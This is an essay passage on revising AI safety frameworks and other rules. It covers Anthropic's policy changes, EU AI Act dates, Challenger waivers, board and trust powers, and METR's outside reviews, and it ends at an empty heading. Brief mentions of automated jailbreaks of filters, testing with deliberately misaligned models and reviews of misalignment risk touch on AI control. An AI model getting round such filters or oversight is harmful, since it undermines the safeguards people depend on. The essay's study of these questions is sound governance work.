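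The jailbreak goal was the easiest to judge because Anthropic had said it would compare its own findings with those of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Its automated system attempted eight questions against three generations of filters, and within 24 to 48 hours it matched the best human entry in one of the 24 pairings and beat it in the other 23. The constitution goal contained several promises but no comparable measure. Anthropic kept some of them, but did less testing with deliberately misaligned models than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That decision may well have been sensible, but outsiders cannot verify it as they could a score.

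Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that such goals are not commitments, and suspects that Anthropic keeps them outside the policy because they change so often. The goals do change often, but their dates made Anthropic explain publicly why it postponed one and retired another, which undated goals would not have done.

Fixed dates also don't adjust when a capability arrives early. In October, the Roadmap described fully automated or dramatically accelerated research as plausible "as soon as early 2027", by which time Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals. On 10 November, the company declared that its automated-research threshold had been met, based only on its forecasts. The target dates did not change automatically with the forecast. Anthropic's goal of comprehensively monitoring its own AI development was still due seven weeks later, and its main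 security goal in July 2027.

### A deadline missed by three days

Longer intervals between evaluations are hard to judge, as Anthropic's case shows. Anthropic finished one round of its three-monthly evaluations three days late in 2024, and later moved to evaluating every six months. It said the extra days had given its teams time to improve elicitation, the techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It added in its changelog that the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of better methods.

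The new rule still had a condition based on scale. Anthropic had to make a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training and tools. Anthropic would therefore have to test a much larger model without waiting six months.

The three-day overrun alone cannot justify Anthropic's decision to double the three-month interval, because a one-week grace period would have covered it. The case for the longer interval depends on how much the tests improved.

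Suppose that a developer's models cross a dangerous threshold at a random moment, and that each round of tests has a probability *p* of revealing it. If the rounds are *T* months apart, the average delay before the developer finds out is

T × (1/p − ½)

Half-yearly tests that never miss a crossing have an average delay of 6 × ½ = 3 months. Quarterly tests have the same average delay if *p* is two-thirds, since 3 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 3. The longer interval therefore shortens the average delay only if the rushed quarterly tests would have missed more than a third of crossings and the half-yearly tests would miss almost none. In the same account of its lapses, Anthropic said the risk was low that it had substantially underestimated its models, which suggests that its quarterly tests missed less than a third of crossings.

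But the formula assumes that each round has an independent chance of finding the problem. A hurried team that repeats the same flawed test every quarter will miss the same ability every time, so extra rounds won't help. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this, because its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques and fixing them required time.

Anthropic therefore appears to have learned a real lesson but chosen a convenient remedy. It could have kept a quick quarterly check and added a thorough evaluation every six months. That would have eased the rush without doubling the longest gap between tests. It could also have said beforehand which improvements the longer interval should produce, so that readers could later judge whether the change was worthwhile.

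### When should the EU's high-risk rules start?

Companies can also face a deadline before anyone is ready for it. The EU AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Providers of these systems have duties on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The original law set fixed dates for these duties to begin: 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products.

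By late 2025, the technical standards were behind schedule. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these standards should help companies turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures. Several governments had also been slow to designate the authorities and testing bodies that the law relies on. On 19 November, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) therefore tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support.

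The proposal combined a trigger with fixed backstop dates. Once the Commission adopted a decision confirming that adequate support for compliance was available, the duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products. If no decision had brought them forward, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series*.

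The law firm William Fry warned businesses in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide, and that the proposal itself might not pass. The firm advised clients to keep preparing for the original date. The trigger also had a design weakness, because "adequate" support is a matter of judgement and the Commission would have been assessing support it was partly responsible for providing.

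Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional start, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They kept the two backstop dates as fixed dates instead. The final votes took place in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

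Lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start to give companies fixed dates they could plan around. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that support was ready, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 1 July, five months before the fixed date. Any confirmation before 2 June 2027 would have brought them forward. The uncertainty would have been limited, because providers of these systems would have had six months' notice of an earlier start and known the latest possible date from the outset. Whether six months is enough depends on how much a company has to redesign.

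Fixed dates are also less certain than they appear. Lawmakers moved the fixed date of August 2026 because the standards weren't ready. In the final regulation, the European Union urges the Commission to have support in place in time "to avoid further delays". If the Commission doesn't, companies will again have to guess whether lawmakers will amend the law before the deadline. In practice, the start still depends on the standards, but no published condition now sets out how.

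The postponement also lets sixteen more months of launches qualify for a permanent exemption. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a CV-screening system on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption within a few years, but until then providers have a reason to put off improvements. An end date for every exempt system would have removed that incentive.

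### What happened to older review schedules

For decades, American regulators have promised to revisit rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programmes that both committed to re-examining a policy and gathered new evidence for that purpose. Of the 32 initiatives they assembled, mostly in environmental protection, health and safety, only five met both criteria.

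More than half of the 32 initiatives failed the first test, which was whether the agency had carried out the initiative and changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of the reviews had happened. Some other initiatives changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety regulator, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. The search was informal, and some reviews may have left no trace, but the researchers could find nothing more even though four presidents from Carter to Clinton had called for reviews of existing regulations.

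Scheduled review worked best for air quality, though the reviews ran late. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years, beginning in 1980. The agency began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It revised the standard for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and dust, in 1987, 1997 and 2006, at intervals about twice as long as the law allowed.

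The late reviews were still useful. The early standard covered all suspended particles, but research showed that smaller ones did more harm, so the EPA narrowed the standard to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress paid for much of this research with the coming reviews in mind. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review creates demand for evidence, since few people will fund studies of a question that officials consider closed. The subject was also well chosen, because by the estimates they cite, air pollution rules accounted for about three-quarters of the measured benefits of US regulation, and particulate matter for 90% of that, or roughly two-thirds of the total.

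Scheduled reviews also need funding. A panel at the US National Academies used to update its recommended intakes of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. After its core government funding ended in 1995, it could review a nutrient only when it had found sponsors for that study. Agency officials similarly told McCray and colleagues that they were reluctant to revisit old rules because they could barely afford to write new ones.

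Sunset laws are meant to overcome this inertia by attaching consequences to inaction. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. More than thirty states followed within about five years. Several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took up so much of legislators' time.

Sunset dates in two federal laws led to different outcomes. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress passed short extensions while it kept debating, then in March 2006 added some safeguards and made fourteen of the provisions permanent. The deadline forced a debate, but only once for most of the provisions. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in September 2004 after ten years. A majority of senators had voted that March to extend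 it, but they had attached the extension to a bill that then failed. As with the imaginary board, a restriction ended even though most of those voting wanted to keep it.

These cases are too few to show how often sunset dates lead to real reconsideration. They suggest that a deadline gets legislators' attention more reliably than a promise to review, but that what they decide may have little to do with whether the rule still works.

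### How often to review an AI safety rule

Frequent reviews catch problems sooner but use up staff time that could go into better tests. Suppose that a review costs *C*, that *n* new problems with a rule arise each year, and that each does harm at a yearly rate of *d* until the next review fixes it. With *T* years between reviews, problems last for T/2 years on average, so the yearly cost is

C/T + n × d × T/2

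The total yearly cost is lowest when the time between reviews, in years, is T = √(2C/(n × d)), where *C* is the cost of a review, *n* is the number of problems that arise each year and *d* is the yearly cost of leaving one unfixed. With invented values of 1 for *C* and 10 for *d*, a rule that develops a problem every two years needs a review about every 7.6 months. If problems arise four times as fast, the best interval falls only by half, to 3.8 months. At that faster rate, quarterly reviews cost 6.5 a year, compared with 11 for annual reviews and 12.8 for monthly ones, so reviewing too often can be as wasteful as reviewing too rarely.

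Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold twice within five months, which suggests that the faster rate is realistic. A developer that waited a year between reviews would have kept a faulty definition through several model launches. A small team could reasonably check every three months whether a framework's thresholds, tests and definitions still fit the newest models. A complete review, with new trials and outside experts, takes longer and could happen once a year, which is also the longest interval that California and the EU code allow.

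Some events should prompt a review without waiting even three months. Aviation safety in the United States relies on investigators who are ready to examine every civil air accident when it happens. McCray and colleagues count this among their five successes, although it follows no review cycle. The National Transportation Safety Board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them. A serious incident, or a model much more capable than its predecessors, could trigger an early review of an AI framework in the same way.

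Reviews will sometimes be late, as the EPA's were. People could sue the EPA, but they usually can't sue a company for missing a date in a voluntary policy, so the policy itself can penalize late reviews. If a quarterly review were more than 30 days overdue, for example, every temporary exemption could lapse and the developer could lose the right to loosen any safeguard until it finished the review. Its leaders would then have a reason to finish on time, and the safeguards protecting the public would stay in place if they didn't.

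## Who should hold the authority to revise a rule?

A penalty for late reviews works only if someone other than the late reviewers can declare the review late. Triggers depend on a similar separation. Changing a rule, or getting around it, involves five powers:

- proposing a change
- deciding whether a stated condition holds
- approving the change
- vetoing it
- granting a one-off exception, which leaves the text alone

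In the illustrative trigger for the pathogen filter, outside laboratories run the trials and a biosafety panel announces whether the results meet the condition. If the chief executive held all five powers instead and wanted the filter gone by launch day, the trigger would not stop them. They could decide that two disappointing trials come close enough to meeting the condition, rewrite the condition, or exempt this one model.

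Taking some of these powers away from the executive helps less than it seems to, because the executive needs only one way around the rule. If the panel judges the trials and the board approves amendments, but the executive can still grant exceptions, the executive can use an exception to remove the filter without approval from the panel or the board.

### Six waivers before Challenger

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, found that NASA already had a rule in force about damage to such seals.

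After a space shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint and eroded the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's procedures, a problem this serious held up launches until engineers had resolved it or given good reason to think that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The Rogers Commission's 1986 report states that the senior officials responsible for approving that launch knew nothing of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers.

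Mulloy did not see this as breaking a rule. He told the commission that a constraint obliged him to address the problem before each flight and to check whether the previous flight had changed the reasons for going ahead. On that reading, every safe landing supported the next waiver, but only weakly. Even if a flaw destroys one flight in 25, six flights in a row have a 78% chance (0.96⁶) of all returning safely.

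Stricter handling of the constraint might not have saved Challenger's crew, because the constraint arose from a nozzle joint and the leak was between two segments of the booster. But stricter handling would have alerted people who could ground the shuttle to the erosion of the seals. The commission found that NASA had no system that made every level of management consider constraints and waivers.

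At NASA, one manager acting alone waived the same rule six consecutive times, which in effect revised it. An AI developer could guard against this by sending every exception to its board within a day and treating a third exception to the same rule as a proposal to change it.

### Who holds each power now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework both divide these powers, but in different ways.

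| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Open; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals |
| Deciding whether a condition holds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice |
| Approving a change | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice |
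| Vetoing a change | Board, by withholding approval | Board, by reversing the decision |
| Granting exceptions | No general provision, but the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Chief executive or a delegate, who can accept remaining risks |

Anthropic's board must approve a rule change before it takes effect, so the existing rule stays in place if the board is too busy or divided to act. At OpenAI, a change takes effect unless the board blocks it, so under the same conditions the change would go through.

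Anthropic's amendment procedure has been stable. The clause quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, about the 2024 version, is nearly identical to today's. But the power to judge models has moved. Under version 1.0, the board approved evaluations in advance. Anthropic ended that in version 2.0, when it removed the named tests from the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer now approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees compliance and decides what the policy means. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the officer, at least one possible recipient is a board member. This guards against misconduct, but a lenient reading of an ambiguous clause by the officer is not clearly a breach that staff could report.

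Google DeepMind has published less about amendments. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies decide whether the company has dealt adequately with a dangerous model. The documents are much less clear about who must approve a change to the framework itself.

OpenAI also has an arrangement that it cannot revise alone. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. A critic told Fortune (2026) that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. They could refuse, whereas no one outside Anthropic can block a change to the RSP.

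### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The trust is meant to provide that accountability, and has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which the trustees must manage for a stated aim rather than for particular beneficiaries.

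The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its special share generally carries no other votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, and since April 2026 they have been entitled to regular briefings and can request an outside review of a Risk Report.

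The trust has a true veto only when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. But the trust cannot veto a change to the RSP. If the board weakened a safeguard over the trustees' objections, the trustees could remove the directors they had chosen, elect others and hope that the new board would restore the safeguard.

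Dismissing directors is a drastic step, so this power works like the costly override in Lohmann's model. Trustees might use it, or credibly threaten to, over a change as large as ending the pause commitment. They would be very unlikely to dismiss a board over a footnote about insiders, and a series of small edits could do a lot of damage without any one of them justifying a dismissal.

Observers disagree about how much the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would matter even in a serious dispute. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and enormously influential, with the ability to block important decisions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the opposite case, based on a provision that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change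 the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers called this a failsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In the pseudonymous analysis *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that allows shareholders to override the trust. The override mechanism must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote in early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the trustees can appoint.

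Vacant board seats also weaken the trust. The trustees choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the certificate then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the tie-breaking vote. If the board had split evenly between the two groups over an amendment to the RSP, he could have decided the vote on a change he had proposed. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

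The founders will be hard to dislodge. Their special share gives them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share lapses only once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. The trust may therefore matter more in twenty years than it does now.

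So the trust has some power, but it isn't a dependable check on revisions. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic could make the trust a much better check by requiring the trust's approval for any amendment that loosens the RSP, as it already does for one kind of Risk Report.

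### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Best, including unpublished results | Strong | Days | To the board |
| Board | Mostly what executives tell it | Moderate, with duties to investors | Weeks | To whoever elects the directors |
| Independent trustees | Briefings and their own expertise | No financial stake | Weeks | Weak if they choose their successors |
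| Staff | Deep but scattered | Jobs and shares | Quick to object, slow to vote | Little |
| Regulator | Limited unless the law compels disclosure | No financial stake, but political pressure | Months or years | To legislators and courts |

Executives are well suited to propose changes, because they will usually be the first to notice that a rule has stopped working. But they are poorly placed to declare that the condition for loosening a rule has been met, for the same reasons that a trigger is worth having. Boards can approve a change but depend on what management shows them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both could question an executive closely about process, but would need help to judge whether an evaluation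 was sound.

The trustees have a similar limitation. Of the four in office in October, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank, one formerly chaired the Federal Reserve, and one is a physicist at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good governance, not AI safety. That is a fair objection to having them judge test results. It is a weaker objection to having them approve amendments, because much of that task is recognising self-serving reasons, and a former central banker presumably has experience judging claims that a target no longer applies.

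Employees may know which tests a team skipped or why an exception suddenly became urgent. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, though until July 2026 it promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. Employees can raise concerns but can't vote on the RSP. Giving them a vote would bring in knowledge that the board lacks, but many own shares whose value depends on the next launch. If a fixed number of employees could force the board to reconsider an amendment, the company would use their knowledge without giving them the final decision.

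A regulator is the only candidate that can bind every developer at once. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties decided whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate. But legislation is slow, and the EU took eight months just to postpone its high-risk rules. A regulator could therefore reasonably enforce minimum safeguards and leave frequent corrections to the companies.

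### Letting outsiders judge the data

Medicine has long experience of having one group judge whether a condition has been met and another make the final decision. In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians examines the results as they accumulate, while the sponsor and the treating doctors do not know which treatment is doing better. The committee can recommend stopping early if the treatment proves clearly helpful or harmful.

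Researchers set statistical boundaries beforehand because each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. If a treatment does nothing and a committee tests it five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A common solution is to require very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 patients, followed this approach. DeMets, Hardy and colleagues described the statistics behind stopping it in a 1984 paper. At the second of seven planned looks, the difference in deaths gave a test statistic of 2.24. That exceeded the conventional cut-off of 1.96 but was well below the boundary for that stage, 3.86, so the trial continued. At the sixth look, in October 1981, the statistic reached 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. The committee also considered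 side effects, how well patients had kept to their treatment and whether more data could change the conclusion, then recommended stopping the trial about nine months ahead of schedule.

The boundary kept the committee from acting on an early run of good results, but members still had to judge whether crossing it was enough reason to stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees treats boundaries as aids to judgement and usually leaves the final decision to the sponsor. The sponsor can reject the committee's advice, but it then knows that independent experts disagreed.

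The biosafety panel in the illustrative trigger has much the same job as a drug trial committee. The laboratories should report to the panel directly, because it would be weaker if the developer chose which results to send it. The panel's task is also harder. A drug trial committee mostly counts deaths and other events, while a panel on AI must also decide whether a laboratory exercise resembles a real attack.

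### Should loosening need more approval than tightening?

The guidance on drug trials also allows a committee to stop a trial for harm with less proof than it would need to stop one for benefit. An equivalent policy for AI safety rules would let a small group tighten a rule but require broader agreement to loosen it. This makes sense if wrongly dropping a safeguard does more damage than wrongly keeping one, and if companies are mostly under pressure to loosen their rules.

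Suppose each member of a seven-person board has a 40% chance of voting to drop a sound rule and a 70% chance of voting to drop an outdated one. As before, dropping a sound rule causes a loss of 40 and keeping an outdated one causes a loss of 10.

| Votes needed | Sound rules dropped | Outdated rules dropped | Expected cost if 30% of rules are outdated | Expected cost if 80% are outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
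| 4 | 29% | 87% | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 10% | 65% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 2% | 33% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 0.2% | 8% | 2.8 | 7.4 |

When most rules are sound, requiring six votes cuts the expected loss by 70% compared with a simple majority. Requiring unanimity is slightly worse than requiring six votes, because it leaves nearly every outdated rule in place. When most rules are outdated, a simple majority is best. The table overstates the benefit of the stricter requirements because it assumes that directors vote independently. If all seven hear the same persuasive presentation from the chief executive, requiring two more votes adds little protection.

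Besides freezing bad rules in place, making safeguards easy to adopt but very hard to remove will make a company hesitate to adopt them. Karnofsky's regret over Anthropic's ambitious first policy suggests that this deterrent is real. One solution is to let a small group tighten a rule for six months, after which the tighter version lapses unless an ordinary majority of the board confirms it. Only confirmed rules would then need a larger majority to loosen.

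Deciding which edits loosen a rule is harder. If the board judged edits by their wording alone, Anthropic would have had to persuade more people before it moved to six-monthly evaluations. When an amendment contains both edits that loosen a rule and edits that don't, as version 2.1 did, the board could vote on each separately. When the wording is ambiguous, the person who proposes a change should not also classify it. Any director or trustee could be allowed to declare an edit a loosening, though this would delay harmless corrections somewhat.

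Anthropic's policy already has a similar asymmetry elsewhere. When a Risk Report covers highly capable models, outside review is required if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the public version leaves out too much, even if the others disagree.

Stricter approval for amendments would also make it more tempting to stretch a rule's meaning instead of changing its text. An officer who cannot get six votes to change a threshold may instead interpret it so that the latest model falls just outside it. Mulloy likewise got around the launch constraint without amending it. A developer that adopts this asymmetry therefore has to apply it to exceptions and official interpretations as well.

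### Personal rules

An engineer may resolve, without telling anyone, to resign if their employer breaks a particular promise. The engineer then writes the rule, judges whether its condition has been met and can grant exceptions. By the time the employer breaks the promise, the engineer may have valuable shares, friends on the team and a sincere belief that careful people do more good by staying.

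An engineer who tells a named colleague about the condition lets someone else ask whether it holds. This works best if the colleague has the written wording, a date to raise the matter, and nothing to lose if the engineer leaves. The colleague cannot enforce anything, but the engineer has to explain any exception to someone who remembers the original promise.

Publishing the conditions lets many more people judge whether they have been met, but it also makes changing one's mind more embarrassing, even when the change is justified. It may also strain relations with an employer, though Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also publicly promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Readers can eventually check whether they gave away that percentage,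 but can't judge whether they are late unless the promise includes a date.

An outside judge can help people, at least with changing habits. In a 2010 study in the Philippines, Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose contents they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who did not receive it. The low take-up suggests that most people will not give someone else the power to judge them, even for a goal they may share.

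The engineer could keep the right to revise the rule but give the colleague three months' notice of any change. If the employer released the dangerous model during those three months, the old wording would still apply.

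## Does outside sign-off restrain changes?

Outsiders who examine AI developers may read confidential reports, interview staff and publish criticism, but they cannot refuse a change to the safety rules under either Anthropic's framework or OpenAI's.

### Checking, reviewing and approving

An outsider can check whether a developer followed its rule, judge whether test results support the developer's conclusions, or decide whether to approve a change to the rule itself. None of these can replace the others, since a company can fully comply with a rule it recently weakened.

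*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and the AI company G42 have committed to compliance reviews, and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Four developers let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

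| Task | Example for the pathogen filter | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance | Did the developer apply the filter to every model it promised to? | Anthropic and G42; OpenAI for security controls |
| Reviewing evidence | Do the laboratory trials show that the unfiltered model is harmless? | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's pilot |
| Approving a change | May the developer drop the filter? | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI |

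Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must send changes to their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to wait for its approval.

### The proposal for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues want outsiders to check whether developers follow their own frameworks, because almost nobody can currently tell. Even directors and employees often can't see what other teams do. The proposal doesn't cover judging whether a framework is any good, which they call an adequacy review.

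The outside reviewer could be an accounting, consulting or law firm, a security auditor, an AI audit firm, or a specialist evaluator such as METR, which employs at least one of the paper's authors. An accounting firm knows how to trace a procedure through a company but may not notice that a test of a model was worthless, so the paper favours pairing one with AI specialists.

The paper describes a minimal and a comprehensive version of the review. In the minimal version, an accounting firm compares organisation charts and published policies with the framework, and the company announces that a review took place. This would catch very little, because a reviewer who sees only how a company intends to govern itself cannot find out that a team skipped a test. In the comprehensive version, reviewers also read internal reports, interview staff, and examine monitoring systems and code. They split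 the framework into individual controls and check each one every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance partly because people behave better when they know an audit is coming. Staff may tell a reviewer things they have not told their managers, but they may also censor themselves. An inaccurate review can damage a company's reputation or give everyone false confidence. Reviews take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, and some of that work is the same for a small company as for a large one.

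Security is a more serious concern, because a reviewer learns where a company's defences are weak. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. It recommends logging every file that reviewers open, splitting sensitive duties between them and keeping some documents in a supervised room. METR (2026) reports two near misses of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May others failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

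Even the comprehensive version would give the reviewer no say over the framework's wording. It could still expose one kind of unannounced weakening, in which practice drifts from the framework while the text stays the same.

### What the RSP requires

Anthropic's annual outside review covers only compliance with the company's main procedural commitments, not outcomes. Those commitments include the procedure for changing the policy. A reviewer could confirm that the board approved an amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and that the company published the new text on time, but would not assess whether the amendment was wise.

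Anthropic must commission a separate outside review of the evidence in a Risk Report if the LTBT requests one, though that review may be private. It must also commission one if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic describes wider use of outside review as an experiment it is working towards.

Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income, reputation and success. Once the LTBT approves them, reviewers receive the whole report except passages that Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the report's information and reasoning, and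 on whether the redactions are fair. They may not disclose confidential details, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish.

The timing of outside review limits its effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the LTBT, and outside reviewers receive it up to a week later. By then, the people who decide on deployment have already decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may require this.

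These reviews could also cover changes to the rules, but only after they were made. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the RSP changed since the previous report, including the new wording of the automated-research threshold. A reviewer of the full report could publicly object to such a change, but Anthropic could still keep it.

Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not requested a review of the August report, and thought they should request one next time at the latest. METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway.

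### METR and the August Risk Report

METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of February's Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so a reviewer without a veto can still get a document changed.

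The terms varied a good deal between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions at its request.

METR had much more information for the automated-research section. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the wider investigation and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

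METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could reach this view because it had read the private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. Nothing in the public version was plainly false, so no outsider could have found the problem by reading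 it carefully.

Readers of METR's own work face a milder version of the same difficulty. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, because a description of how AI accelerates research also shows others how to do it, but the public still has to take METR's word for a good deal of the assessment.

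Even with full access, METR could not settle whether the rate of progress had doubled. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's capabilities index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team, but not all, concluded that the true rate had about doubled. If a change to Anthropic's rules had required METR to certify whether the rate had doubled, METR could not have done so with much confidence. An outside approver therefore needs instructions for when the evidence is unclear, just as an internal one does.

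### What Anthropic did next

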